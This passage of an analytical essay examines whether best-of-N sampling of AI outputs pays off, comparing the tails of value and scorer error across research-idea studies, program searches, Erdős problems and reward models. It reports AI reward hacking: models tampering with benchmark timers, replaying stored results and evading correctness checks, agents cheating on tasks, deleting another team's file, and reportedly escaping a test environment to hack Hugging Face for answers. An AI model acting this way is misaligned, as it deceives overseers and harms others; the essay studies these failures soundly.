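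The work in these datasets had also passed a filter before anyone measured it. Journals had accepted the papers, examiners had granted the patents, investors had chosen the start-ups, and someone had thought the aid programmes worth studying. Even if the quality of all drafts were normally distributed, the top 1% would look skewed, with most just above the cutoff and a few far above it. So a skewed distribution among published work is weak evidence about drafts. A heavy tail is better evidence, because a filter that only sets a minimum quality multiplies the probability of every value above that minimum by the same constant, which can't turn a light tail into a heavy one.

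The filter does change how many outputs a user needs to generate. If only one draft in 100 is good enough to publish, a paper in the top 1% of published work is one draft in 10,000. An AI's raw outputs are comparable to drafts, so a user who generated 100 of them would have about a 1% chance of getting such a paper.

The best opportunities can also be filtered out, because someone has already taken them. Vaccinating children was among the most cost-effective interventions in the data, but 80,000 Hours notes that the Gates Foundation and international agencies already fund nearly all of those opportunities. Similarly, people may have already carried out the best ideas an AI could propose, and an output that repeats one adds nothing, however highly it scores.

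## What is known about the outputs of AI systems

Data on papers, patents and aid programs show how much value varies across the work of many people on many problems. Best-of-N selects from a narrower set, one model's outputs for one prompt, so none of the variation comes from differences between authors or between problems.

Suppose value across a whole field is lognormal with σ = 1.14, as citations roughly are, and differences between authors and between problems account for three-quarters of the variance in log value. Repeated samples on one problem then have σ = 0.57, and the one-in-10,000 output is worth about 8 times the median, compared with 69 times across the field. A study that pools a model's outputs from thousands of different prompts can therefore find a heavy tail that wouldn't help anyone searching on a single prompt.

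### Repetition and the effective N

A model that answers the same prompt many times also repeats itself. *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* measured this for the 4,000 seed ideas that its model wrote on each topic. The paper represented each idea's meaning as a vector of numbers and counted an idea as a duplicate if its similarity to any earlier one was above 0.8 (identical ideas score 1). The prompt included the titles of earlier ideas and an instruction to avoid them, but the share of new ideas in each batch still kept falling, and the number of distinct ideas leveled off at about 200.

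If a duplicate has the same value as the idea it repeats, the effective N is the number of distinct ideas, which is 200 instead of 4,000. This reduces the expected best value more when value is heavy-tailed. For normally distributed value, the expected best falls from 3.6 standard deviations above the mean to 2.7. For a Pareto distribution with α = 2 and a minimum of 1, it falls from 112 to 25.

If the model writes idea j with probability p_j, the expected number of distinct ideas after N draws is

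Σ_j [1 − (1 − p_j)^N].

Common ideas appear early and then only repeat, so the later growth of this sum comes from ideas the model rarely writes. An idea with a probability of one in a million has a 0.4% chance of appearing among 4,000 outputs, however good it is.

The figure of 200 is a rough guide to the effective N. The effective N could be higher, because two proposals with the same core idea can differ in a detail that decides whether the experiment works. It could also be lower, because proposals that look different can rest on the same mistaken assumption and fail together.

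### Distinct ideas of the same kind

Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026), in *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, studied the kinds of ideas that models propose. They collected 11,683 published papers in machine learning and the natural sciences, and for each identified four to eight earlier papers that had probably inspired it. They then gave nine models the titles and abstracts of those earlier papers and asked for a new idea. One of the nine, GPT-5.4-mini, also sorted all the human and AI ideas into seven kinds of research gap and seven kinds of method.

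A wish to connect separate lines of work motivated 12% of the human ideas and 47% to 64% of the models', depending on the model. Combining or unifying existing approaches was the main method in 5% of the human ideas and 23% to 39% of the models'. The study also reports entropy, which measures how evenly ideas are spread over the categories. By our conversion, the entropy for research gaps is equivalent to about six equally common categories for the human ideas and between three and four and a half for the models'.

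Each model wrote one idea per set of papers, so these figures describe its ideas across thousands of prompts. Pooling prompts can only add variety, so repeated answers to a single prompt must on average be at least as concentrated. But the comparison doesn't show how varied a researcher's first ideas would be, because the human ideas had all passed peer review and the models' ideas were unfiltered.

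Ideas of the same kind can vary widely in value, since a proposal to connect two fields can be anything from useless to excellent. The clustering matters when the best opportunity on a topic is of a kind that the model seldom proposes. For example, if the best idea would expose an overlooked flaw in a standard method, a user may have to generate a great many proposals to connect fields before seeing it.

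### What ratings of ideas can show

The best-known ratings of AI-generated research ideas come from a 2024 study that used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model now long out of date. In it, 79 researchers reviewed 49 ideas from each of three sources without knowing where each idea came from. They rated the AI ideas as more novel than the human ones (5.6 against 4.9 out of 10). The table gives the overall scores, averaged over the reviews of each idea.

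| Source of the 49 ideas | Mean | Standard deviation | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 4.69 | 1.16 | 6.67 |
| AI, chosen by an AI ranker | 4.83 | 1.34 | 7.50 |
| AI, chosen by a researcher | 5.32 | 1.24 | 7.50 |

In each row, the best idea is no more than two standard deviations above the mean. The best of 49 draws from a normal distribution would be about 2.2 standard deviations above it, so the scores show no sign of a heavy tail. But the scale stops at 10, which limits how heavy the tail of the scores could be.

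Random disagreement among reviewers may account for most of the spread in the table. Single reviews had a standard deviation of 1.7 to 1.9, and each idea had slightly more than two reviews on average. If all the ideas in a row were equally good and reviewers disagreed at random, their average scores would still have a standard deviation of 1.1 to 1.2, which is nearly all of the spread in the table.

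Scientists also rate the same idea differently at different times. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (Zhang, Wang and Chen, 2025), 63 researchers rated the same idea twice, typically about three weeks apart. The reliability of the overall rating was 0.59, where 1 would be perfect, so about 40% of the variance was noise. A single researcher's rating had to move by 4.4 points out of 10 to confidently count as a change of opinion.

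Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, recruited 43 researchers to carry out 24 AI ideas and 19 human ideas from the 2024 study. Each researcher spent about 100 hours on an idea and wrote a short paper, and 58 reviewers then rated the results blind. The AI ideas' average scores fell by 1.0 point for novelty and by 1.8 to 2.0 points for excitement, effectiveness and overall quality. The human ideas' scores fell by 0.6 points for overall quality and hardly at all on the other measures. After execution, the AI ideas scored slightly lower than the human ideas for overall quality, 3.4 against 4.0, but with so few projects this difference could easily be due to chance.

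The researchers' changes to the AI ideas probably don't explain why those ideas did worse. They made about three changes per project to both kinds of idea, all to details of the experiments. Six AI ideas lost a planned study with human participants, but leaving those six out didn't change the conclusions. A better explanation is that reviewers of a bare proposal tend to assume the method will work. Once reviewers had results, they also noticed missing comparisons, heavy computing requirements and weak performance.

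If every AI idea had lost the same two points, best-of-N would be unaffected, because the ranking would stay the same. But scores before and after the work were only weakly correlated on most measures, which is more worrying for selection. For excitement, the correlation among the AI ideas was negative, though a sample of 24 ideas makes this weak evidence. Picking the proposal that reviewers like best may therefore be little better than picking one at random, however heavy the tail of value is.

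### Running the ideas by machine

In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, Si, Yang and colleagues (2026) built a system that turns a model's idea into code, runs it and measures the result. This let them test thousands of ideas, while people can carry out a few dozen. The first of their two tasks was to train a small model to solve math problems, and the starting method reached 48.0% accuracy. The second was to train a small language model from scratch within 25 minutes to the lowest possible loss (prediction error), and the starting method reached a loss of 3.255.

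Best-of-N beat both starting methods with only 50 ideas from each model. One model's best idea reached 60.4% on the first task, and another model's best reached a loss of 3.237 on the second.

The team then ran longer searches, with 500 ideas per model on the first task and 800 on the second. In these searches, the models could see earlier results and build on them. On the math task, the average idea scored between 44% and 48%, depending on the model and the type of idea, so a typical idea did not help. The best idea scored 69.4%, far above the average but about level with the best student in a Stanford class that had the same assignment (68.8%).

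On the other task, how far the winner stands out depends on the scale, as in the earlier example of program speedups. The best loss was 3.141, which looks only slightly lower than 3.255, but the winning recipe cut the time needed to reach a fixed loss of 3.28 from 35.9 minutes to 19.7.

On the second task, the best human recipe on a public leaderboard needed only 2.1 minutes, which made it nine times as fast as the search's winner. Claude 4.5 Opus kept finding better ideas as the search went on, but Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 leveled off early. A ceiling on value can't explain why they leveled off on this task, because a much faster recipe existed. They leveled off because they were unlikely to produce any of the good ideas that remained.

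On the second task with GPT-5, Si and colleagues found that building on earlier results clearly beat best-of-N with the same number of ideas (up to 240). The winners therefore did not come purely from rare lucky draws. A search that improves on its own results can make large gains even if each round's results are thin-tailed.

Training can make that tail thinner still, and a developer who judges a model by its average output could mistake this for progress. The team trained a smaller model, Qwen3-30B, to propose ideas that scored well. Its average accuracy on the math task rose from 25% to 34% (ideas that failed to run counted as zero), but the best idea in each batch showed no clear improvement. On the other task, two simple ideas made up 51 of the 128 outputs in a batch at the start of training and 119 at the end, so a user would have needed more than eight times as many outputs to see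 the same number of other ideas.

These results are all scores. The true value of the winning ideas could be lower, because the team didn't test whether they also work for larger models or on other data.

### Large program searches

AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, searches for programs on a larger scale. A language model proposes small changes to a program, and the system keeps a change if it raises the score. According to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a run can last several days and produce tens of thousands of programs, and users often look mainly at the best score so far. That score alone doesn't show how far ahead of the others the best program was.

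*Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior Between Humans and LLMs* (2026) used AlphaEvolve to search for programs that predict how people and language models behave. For every dataset, the best program predicted only slightly better than many others of differing complexity, so the researchers chose the simplest program whose score was within 0.005 of the best. We would expect such a small lead if behavior is only partly predictable and many programs capture most of the predictable part.

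*EliteTable* (2026) reports scores for typical candidates as well as winners. In this study, a language model wrote programs to control simulated machines and improved the programs over ten generations. The study ran ten separate searches for each of six tasks. The table gives median scores; higher is better.

| Task | Candidates, generation 1 | Winners, generation 1 | Candidates, generation 10 | Winners, generation 10 |
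|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole | 21 | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| Driving up a steep hill | −200 | −120 | −120 | −115 |
| Swinging up a jointed arm | −500 | −82 | −83 | −75 |
| Landing a spacecraft | −424 | −33 | 126 | 258 |
| Walking on two legs | −106 | −40 | −31 | −8 |
| Racing a car | −60 | 226 | 555 | 775 |

In the first generation, the winners scored far above the typical program on every task. On the hill and arm tasks, the typical program scored −200 and −500, the scores for never reaching the goal, while the winner reached it. The gap on those two tasks therefore doesn't necessarily indicate a heavy tail. By the tenth generation, the typical program had roughly matched or passed the first generation's winners on all six tasks.

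Later progress depended on how much room for improvement the first winners had left. In pole balancing, they had already reached the maximum score of 500. On the hill and arm tasks, nine more generations improved scores only a little. The landing and racing programs kept improving by large amounts, so the first winners on those tasks had been far from any limit.

The scoring rule also affects these patterns. *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (2026) explains that AlphaEvolve needs a score that rises smoothly as programs improve, because otherwise the search tends to stagnate or exploit loopholes in the scorer. With a smooth score, the search can reach a distant solution in many small steps. A user who drew complete programs independently, as in best-of-N, might find the same solution only once in a billion draws. We can therefore infer little about the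 tail of independent draws from the size of the steps in a successful run.

### Attempts on open problems

Mathematics has an unusually good way to score outputs, since a computer can check a formal proof. It also has a large set of public problems, including more than a thousand left by Paul Erdős, which the mathematician Thomas Bloom tracks on a website.

Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, ran a Google DeepMind research agent called Aletheia on all 700 problems that the site listed as open in December 2025. They published the failures along with the successes:

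- The agent's own checks passed 212 answers as potentially correct.
- Mathematicians could give a definite verdict on 200 of these, and found 63 technically correct.
- Of the 63, only 13 answered the question that Erdős had meant to ask.
- Five of the 13 seemed to be at least partly new.
- None of the five was worth a research paper by itself.

Google DeepMind (2026) later put the number of autonomous solutions at four. The other 50 technically correct answers solved a misread or badly worded version of the problem, often a trivial one. A proof checker would have accepted those too if someone had formalized the wrong statement. Proof checkers also cannot determine whether a result was already in the literature, and finding that out took more work than checking the proofs. So even in mathematics, a perfect check of correctness would not fully measure value.

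Other early attempts had similar results. The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem* describes a database of AI attempts, of which only 1% to 2% succeeded. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) calls the January 2026 solutions low-hanging fruit. One of the problems had appeared in a 2012 test for choosing China's olympiad team.

Larger searches are harder to judge. *Mathematical Discovery in the Wild* (2026) scanned 34,890 papers in one branch of mathematics, found 42,483 passages that seemed to state an open problem, and obtained 126 candidate solutions. It does not guarantee that any of them is correct or new. At the rate found for Aletheia's 200 candidates, about three would be both, but this search used a more recent model, which may have done better.

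By the summer of 2026, AI had also solved a few famous Erdős problems, including the unit distance conjecture. To test whether it could do this reliably, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, selected 68 conjectures from the 652 problems still open. Bloom chose conjectures whose solution would deserve a paper in a high-level journal. Five models each had one attempt per conjecture, with a budget of $300, and had to write a proof that a computer could check. GPT-6 Astra solved two, and the other four solved none.

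Adamczewski and Bloom then made further attempts with GPT-6 Astra, some with larger budgets. This brought the total to five conjectures, one of which Erdős had posed in 1931. The next table shows how often the attempts on each one succeeded.

| Problem | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|
| #74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| #126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| #1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
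| #548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| #571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |
| 56 others | 0 of 172 | |

This is some of the best evidence on what repeated sampling adds. Nearly all the variation is between problems. Two problems were solved on every attempt, three were solved on some attempts, and 56 were never solved in two to five attempts each. The remaining seven had at most one completed attempt. Repeating the whole set would mostly produce new proofs of #74 and #126, which are worth little once each problem has one. On a first look, the 12 solutions to #74, #126 and #1 contained only seven distinct arguments.

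But the extra attempts did find solutions. A user who tried #548 or #571 only once would probably have concluded that the model couldn't solve it. The five conjectures cost more than $220,000, or about $44,000 each, compared with $10,000 each in the benchmark run. Some of that money went on problems that the model had already solved, so a better-planned search would have cost less.

These figures are already out of date. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) lists 17 of the 68 conjectures as solved by October 29, 2026, many of them through OpenAI's release of more than 700 proofs. The list doesn't show how much of this progress came from better models and how much from more attempts.

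### Why famous successes don't reveal the tail

The most valuable results are the least informative about the tail. In September 2026, Live Science reported in "Why would you ruin your career?" that about 10,000 OpenAI agents had solved the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours by proving that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. If all the agents ran the whole time, the work took about 100 years of agent time. The result is worth far more than a typical Erdős solution, which rules out a low ceiling on the value of AI outputs.

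We can't tell how heavy the tail is from a single best result unless we also know how many attempts it took. Under a power law with a minimum of 1 and tail exponent α, the best of N draws is worth about N^(1/α), so a best result worth v suggests that α is about ln N / ln v. Suppose a laboratory announces a result worth 1,000 times the minimum. That suggests α = 1 if it took a thousand attempts, α = 2 if it took a million, and α = 3 if it took a billion. An α of 1 would justify enormous searches, but an α of 3 would not.

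The number of attempts is usually not reported. Adamczewski and Bloom quote the mathematician Terence Tao: "Successes are announced and failures are not." Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* adds that the most impressive results have come from AI companies, which have disclosed little about the experiments behind them. We know that roughly 10,000 agents worked on Navier–Stokes, but not which other problems OpenAI's agents tried and failed to solve. The 10,000 agents also may not have made 10,000 independent attempts, since agents can share partial results and divide up the work.

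Human ideas complicate the count further. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of Buckmaster's unpublished work, while OpenAI denies having seen that work. If Buckmaster is right, the agents started from a promising approach, and a search without it might have needed far more attempts. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) reports that a public register of AI work on Erdős problems had more entries for collaboration with people, literature searches and formalizing proofs than for AI working alone.

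Even the value of these results comes mostly from the choice of problem. A proof about Navier–Stokes is worth about the same whichever agent finds it, and its importance was clear before the search began. It is worth far more than the answer to an obscure Erdős question because the problems differ in importance. That is a good reason to choose problems carefully, but it isn't evidence of how much 10,000 answers to one prompt differ in value.

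A complete list of important results could show the shape of the tail across problems, though not the number of attempts. *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (2026) lists 50 open problems that papers claim to have resolved with AI, 14 of them related to Erdős. It warns that this is not a definitive count of problems solved by AI.

### Estimating a tail from model scores

An alternative is to score many outputs and fit a tail to the scores. *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (Zhou, 2026) shows how easily this goes wrong. Zhou had four open-weight models continue 30,000 prompts each and used a classifier to score the toxicity of every continuation from 0 to 1. Zhou pre-registered the rules before the main runs to avoid picking a flattering analysis afterwards.

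Zhou then fitted the generalized Pareto distribution, which the biologists had also used. Its shape parameter κ is 1/α for a power law, zero for an exponential and negative for a bounded tail. Above the 95th percentile of the toxicity scores, κ was between 0.9 and 1.2 for all four models. Taken at face value, this means the tail is extremely heavy, with α near 1.

A score that can't exceed 1 can't have a heavy tail, and the fitted curve failed a standard test of fit for three of the four models. For one model, κ was 1.2 above the 95th percentile (suggesting an extremely heavy tail) but −1.0 (suggesting a sharp upper bound) above the 99th, where many scores were crowded against the limit.

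Zhou next converted each score s to ln(s/(1 − s)), which has no upper or lower limit. Above the 99th percentile of the converted scores, κ ranged from −0.18 to about zero. Zhou concludes that the true tails are light and that the apparent heavy tails were an artifact of the bounded scale.

The first half of that conclusion seems too strong. When s is small, the converted score is almost exactly ln s, and taking logarithms turns any power law into an exponential. So we would also see a κ near zero if toxicity followed a power law over most of its range. It is safer to conclude that the shape of a tail depends on the scale of the score, and that a classifier's output has no natural scale.

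Small samples are a separate trap. In a pilot with 2,000 prompts, Zhou compared one model with a version of itself that had random noise added to its inputs, and κ differed by 0.28. With 30,000 prompts the difference shrank to 0.009. The pilot had only 100 scores above the threshold, and its curves had passed the test of fit. For a comparison between two conditions with shape near κ, detecting a difference of Δ with 80% power at the 5% level requires at least

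n = 15.7 · (1 + κ)² / Δ²

observations above the threshold in each condition. For a difference of 0.10 near κ = 0, that is about 1,570, or 31,400 outputs per condition if the threshold is the 95th percentile. Near κ = 0.5, which corresponds to α = 2, it is more than twice as many.

Zhou measured toxicity, not usefulness, so the result is not evidence that the value of AI outputs is light-tailed. The study also used one output for each of 30,000 prompts, so the tails it measured reflect differences between prompts as well as between answers.

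Deciding whether extreme selection is worthwhile requires less precision. By the same formula, telling a power law with α = 2 from an exponential takes only about 100 observations above the threshold in each condition, or 2,000 outputs. For the results to apply to best-of-N, the outputs would have to be distinct answers to the same prompt, and the score would have to measure something the user wants in its own units, such as hours of computing time saved. If only one output in 20 is distinct, as with the 2024 research ideas, 2,000 distinct outputs would take at least 40,000 draws, and a model that runs out of new ideas might never produce them.

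## Whether scorers' errors are lighter-tailed than value

A user who knew exactly how heavy the tail of V is would still need to compare it with the tail of the error X. Evidence about X is harder to get, because detecting an error requires a second, better measurement of the same output.

A natural first guess is that the scorers that are wrong least often also have the lightest error tails. That would put proof checkers first, then measured performance (such as a program's running time), test suites, learned reward models, and finally people judging plans. An extreme error looks different for each of them:

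- A proof checker can accept a false theorem because of a bug in the checker. More often it accepts a valid proof of the wrong statement, like most of the technically correct Erdős answers in the previous section.
- A timer can report an impossible speed because the program being timed has tampered with it.
- A test suite can pass a program that has obtained the answers instead of computing them. In July 2026 a group of OpenAI agents broke out of their test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face in search of the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).
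- A reward model can give a top score to text that no reader would want.
- A person can approve a disastrous plan because it was persuasive.

A scorer that is usually accurate can still have a heavy error tail. A timer is nearly always right, for example, but a program that tampers with it can make the recorded speed arbitrarily high. By contrast, a reward model is often wrong about ordinary answers, yet its scores may stay within a narrow range.

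### Pass or fail

Proof checkers and most test suites give only two scores, so their errors can't be larger than 1. The size of the error then matters less than how often wrong outputs pass. Suppose each attempt has a probability p of being right and passing, and a probability f of being wrong and passing. The chance that a passing output is right is

p / (p + f),

whatever N is.

If one attempt in 100 produces a wrong program that passes the tests, 98% of passing programs are right on a task the model solves half the time, but only 9% are right on a task it solves once in 1,000 attempts. Drawing more samples raises the chance of finding a passing program but doesn't change either percentage. A test suite that works well on everyday tasks can therefore pass mostly wrong programs on hard ones, where a user has the most reason to draw thousands of outputs.

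### Reward models' scores look light-tailed

In 2024, Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores of two reward models that are now long out of date, a small one built on Pythia 1.4B and the larger Starling 7B-alpha. They examined the scores for 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and Starling's scores for another 16,000 sequences that the chat model Llama 7B-chat wrote.

Pythia's scores for random tokens and Starling's scores for the chat model's text were close to normally distributed. It was unclear whether Starling's scores for random tokens were heavy-tailed. Their tail was heavier than a normal distribution's and included an outlier that could indicate a heavy tail, but the Hill estimator was consistent with a light tail.

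They also ran an optimizer that searched for high-scoring token sequences, to probe further into the tail than sampling can. The best sequence it found scored 2.2, while the chat model's own text averaged 0.3. The chat model would write that sequence with a probability of about 1 in 10^582, so no realistic best-of-N search would find it.

A light-tailed score suggests a light-tailed error, but doesn't prove it. Kwa and colleagues note that value and error could both be heavy-tailed and cancel out, though they don't expect this in practice. If value and error are independent, a light upper tail in their sum means that both have light upper tails, so the same measurements would also imply that value is light-tailed, at least on the reward model's scale. That scale is arbitrary, and an answer that scores two points higher could be worth a hundred times as much to the user. So we can't tell from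 these results which tail is heavier in units that a user cares about.

Li, Qian and Mou (2026), in *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search*, found a similar pattern with a newer reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2. They took two partial answers to a problem from AIME 2024, a mathematics contest for high-school students, and had a language model complete each one 5,000 times. The bulk of the score distribution was irregular, but its upper tail closely followed a truncated normal (the part of a normal curve above some cutoff). They could therefore predict the expected top score of a large search from a much smaller sample.

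The model that wrote these answers had only a billion parameters and probably got nearly all of them wrong. If so, V was zero for nearly all of them, and the measured tail was that of the scorer's error. This would be more direct evidence than the 2024 result, but 5,000 samples are too few to reveal an error that occurs once in a million.

### The race between right and wrong answers

Best-of-N can still fail when scorers' errors are normally distributed. As the first section noted, Yano and colleagues found that as N grows, best-of-N eventually selects a wrong answer if wrong answers' scores have a larger spread than right answers' scores, even when right answers score higher on average.

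1. The highest of n normal scores is about √(2 ln n) standard deviations above the mean.
2. The best right answer therefore scores about μ_c + σ_c√(2 ln n), and the best wrong answer about μ_w + σ_w√(2 ln n).
3. These are equal when √(2 ln n) = (μ_c − μ_w) / (σ_w − σ_c), which gives

n* = exp[(μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²)].

The right answers' lead in the average is fixed, while the wrong answers' advantage from a wider spread keeps growing with n. (This is a case of error that depends on value, which an earlier section covered.)

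For a worked example, we can use the scores that an 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model gave to answers on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. Right answers had a mean of 6.4 and a variance of 2.2, and wrong ones had a mean of 2.5 and a variance of 7.5. The standard deviations are 1.48 and 2.74, so

n* = exp[3.9² / (2 × 1.255²)] ≈ 125.

On MATH, a harder set of problems, the same reward model's figures give an n* of about 25,000.

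If the GSM8K scores were exactly normal and half of the answers were right, we calculate that accuracy would peak at about 86% after roughly ten draws, not at the crossover. It would fall to 77% at 125 draws but stay above 50% until well past 1,000. The normal model may exaggerate this fall, because both sets of scores are skewed toward low values, so part of the wrong answers' extra variance comes from very bad scores, which never win.

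Yano and colleagues tested the theory on 2,878 pairs of a problem and a language model, with 10,000 stored answers for each. Right answers had the higher average score in 89% of pairs. In 71%, their average was higher but their spread was smaller, the condition under which selection eventually fails under the theory.

Even so, overall accuracy with the 8-billion-parameter Skywork model kept rising, from 33% at 32 draws to 39% at 8,192. Presumably, for most problems that meet the condition, either the crossover came at too many draws to matter or the scores weren't close enough to normally distributed. In the subset of cases where accuracy did decline, it was 15.7% at 32 draws, 16.2% at 256 and only 4.9% at 8,192.

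They also proposed a stopping rule that doesn't require knowing which answers are right. It fits two normal curves to the scores, treats the one with the higher mean as the right answers, and stops sampling once n passes the estimated n*. At the largest budget, this saved 28% of the draws and left overall accuracy almost unchanged. In the declining cases, it raised final accuracy from 4.9% to 8.6%, still only about half the accuracy at 32 draws. The rule can backfire when wrong answers have the higher average and the smaller spread, because accuracy then falls at first and recovers later. Only 1.4% of cases fit this pattern.

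### Record scores from broken tests

A normal distribution models error poorly when an output can interfere with its own measurement. Some of the best-documented cases involve GPU kernels, small programs that do the arithmetic of neural networks on graphics chips. The benchmark KernelBench scores a kernel by how many times faster it runs than standard code.

In *CUDA-L1*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to write kernels and rewarded it for their speed. The model learned to distort the timing by creating extra streams, which are separate queues of work on the chip. The benchmark reported an 18-fold speedup, although the computation was no faster. The final results showed a median speedup of 1.42 and a mean of 3.12 across 250 tasks.

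A few real speedups were larger than the fake 18-fold one. One kernel ran 64 times as fast as the standard code because it replaced a full matrix multiplication with a much simpler operation that gave the same result. If we pooled all the tasks, value would seem to have a longer tail than this error, but best-of-N compares outputs for a single task. On a typical task, where a correct kernel runs about 40% faster than the standard code, a fake 18-fold speedup outscores every correct candidate.

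*SOL-ExecBench* (2026) reports that its checks for such exploits rejected 589 kernels, or 14.5% of all submissions from AI agents. The table lists the four most common types, and the last column gives our own estimate of how far each could inflate a score.

| Exploit | Share of submissions | Possible false gain |
|---|---|---|
| Computing with lower numerical precision | 6.4% | Limited, since the kernel still does the work |
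| Replacing the timing functions | 3.3% | Unlimited |
| Hiding work in streams that the timer doesn't record | 2.5% | Very large |
| Replaying stored results | 1.6% | Very large |

The most common exploit is probably the least harmful to selection. Replacing the timer is half as common, but it can produce any score. If each submission had a 3.3% chance of replacing the timer, a search with N = 64 would include at least one such kernel 88% of the time.

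Other teams have had similar trouble. Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* describes kernels that did nothing but passed because of how the evaluation reused memory. *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* reports that the start-up claimed speedups of 10 to 100 times, then apologized after finding that its system had avoided the correctness check in some cases.

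Repairing the benchmark removes known exploits but may leave others. *KernelBench-Verified* (2026) corrected the baseline and added hidden tests, after which 453 best-of-5 winners still showed a speedup. Two AI models then read each winner's code to look for remaining exploits. This makes the score depend partly on learned judges, so the tail of the score's errors depends on the judges' mistakes.

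Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, covers a wider range of work. It reports the share of runs in which an agent cheated on an ordinary task, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives rates from 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one example, an agent that was supposed to free up space in a shared cache deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using.

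Even at the lowest rate, 0.8% per run, a search of 100 runs has a 55% chance of including at least one case of cheating. But that rate is an average, and it could differ widely between scenarios. Cheating could occur in one run in 125 in every scenario, or in one run in five in a single scenario and in none of the other 24.

The tracker also measures how often agents cheat, but not how much cheating raises their scores. Like the manipulated outputs in an earlier section, a cheating run misleads best-of-N only if it can outscore the best honest run.

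### Large errors in careful measurements

Errors can be heavy-tailed even when nobody is trying to fool the scorer. At Bing, as we saw, averaging over millions of users keeps random error close to normal, but most measurements also have errors that averaging doesn't remove.

Bailey (2016), in *Not Normal*, studied 41,000 scientific measurements of 3,200 quantities. For every pair of measurements of the same quantity, Bailey divided the difference by the pair's combined uncertainty, as the researchers themselves had stated it:

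z = |x₁ − x₂| / √(u₁² + u₂²).

If errors were normal and the stated uncertainties were right, z would exceed 5 in about six pairs out of ten million. The table shows how often it did and the tail index of the Student t distribution Bailey fitted to each field.

| Field | Pairs with z above 5 | Tail index |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons between laboratories | 12% | 1.6 |
| Nuclear physics | 3.3% | 2.0 |
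| Particle physics | 2.4% | 2.8 |
| Medicine | 2.0% | 3.3 |

The largest disagreement between laboratories was over the radioactivity of a water sample, which one laboratory reported as 139,352 ± 0.82 becquerels per kilogram when the true value was about 31. Experts make such errors too. In 1996 Germany's national metrology institute published a value for Newton's gravitational constant that was 50 standard uncertainties from the accepted one, and it took eight years to find the mistaken assumption behind it.

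These indices are in the same range as several estimates for value in earlier sections, such as about 2 to 3 for citations and 1.4 for start-up returns. When two tails have nearly the same index, their relative scale matters a lot. If both have index 2 and errors are typically a tenth the size of values, an error above any high level is 100 times rarer than a value above it. So a scorer with heavy-tailed errors can still be good enough if its errors are usually small relative to the values.

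Bailey also proposed an explanation in which independent checks make the tail of errors lighter. Researchers look for mistakes by repeating a measurement under different conditions, and these checks are more likely to reveal large errors. Suppose an error has to get past k independent checks, and the frequency of errors of size t falls like t^(−a) before checking. The surviving errors then have a tail index of about k − 1 + a, so each additional independent check raises the index by about 1. Since the measured indices are low, Bailey infers that few checks are truly independent.

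The lightest tail in the study, with an index of about 10, came from six leading national laboratories that share methods and regularly compare results. They were measuring physical standards such as length and mass. When they measured the chemical content of samples, the index was only about 2. If the model carries over to AI, a user should add checks that work in different ways, because five copies of the same reward model would mostly make the same mistakes.

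### Which tail is heavier?

In an online discussion of the 2024 results, Kwa expected error to be heavier-tailed than value by default. Kwa argued that most measures work only because people notice when a measure stops tracking the goal and improve it, and that reward hacking often produces very high scores. A commenter thought that both tails are extremely heavy, neither clearly more so, and that almost any outcome is possible if error and value are not independent. Kwa allowed that errors could be smaller than values if the reward model is as smart as the AI it scores and developers keep updating it with new data.

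The kernel benchmarks support Kwa on both points. Fixed tests gave record scores to worthless kernels, and researchers then found the exploits and repaired the tests. To find an exploit, the user needs to inspect only the winners, and checking the top ten of 10,000 kernels takes a thousandth of the work of checking them all. But if 3.3% of the kernels replace the timer, the top 330 could all be fakes, so after finding the first one the user would have to filter out the others automatically and rank the remaining kernels again.

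This kind of repair also requires someone who can recognize a fake by inspecting it. An engineer can read a kernel's code and time it again with a different tool. But a research plan that has persuaded one expert may well persuade the next, and its flaws may not appear until someone has carried it out. So I expect Kwa's default to hold longer for ambitious plans than for code.

Mathematicians also dispute whether the most reliable scorers measure the right thing. In September 2026, 25 Fields medalists signed a declaration, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, objecting to AI companies' use of famous problems as a benchmark. They accepted that AI can now solve major problems, but argued that the goal of mathematics is understanding and that solved problems are only a proxy for it.

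If V is understanding, a proof checker is no longer a near-perfect scorer. Its largest error would be on a correct proof of a famous conjecture from which mathematicians learn nothing. This objection matters less to a user who only needs to know that a statement is true, such as an engineer who wants a guarantee that a program can't crash.

### Better scoring or more samples

Someone with a fixed budget can spend it on more outputs or on a better scorer. Drug companies face the same choice when they screen molecules. In *When Quality Beats Quantity*, Scannell and Bosley (2016) wanted to explain why the inflation-adjusted cost of developing a new drug rose nearly 100-fold between 1950 and 2010, while screening became much faster and cheaper.

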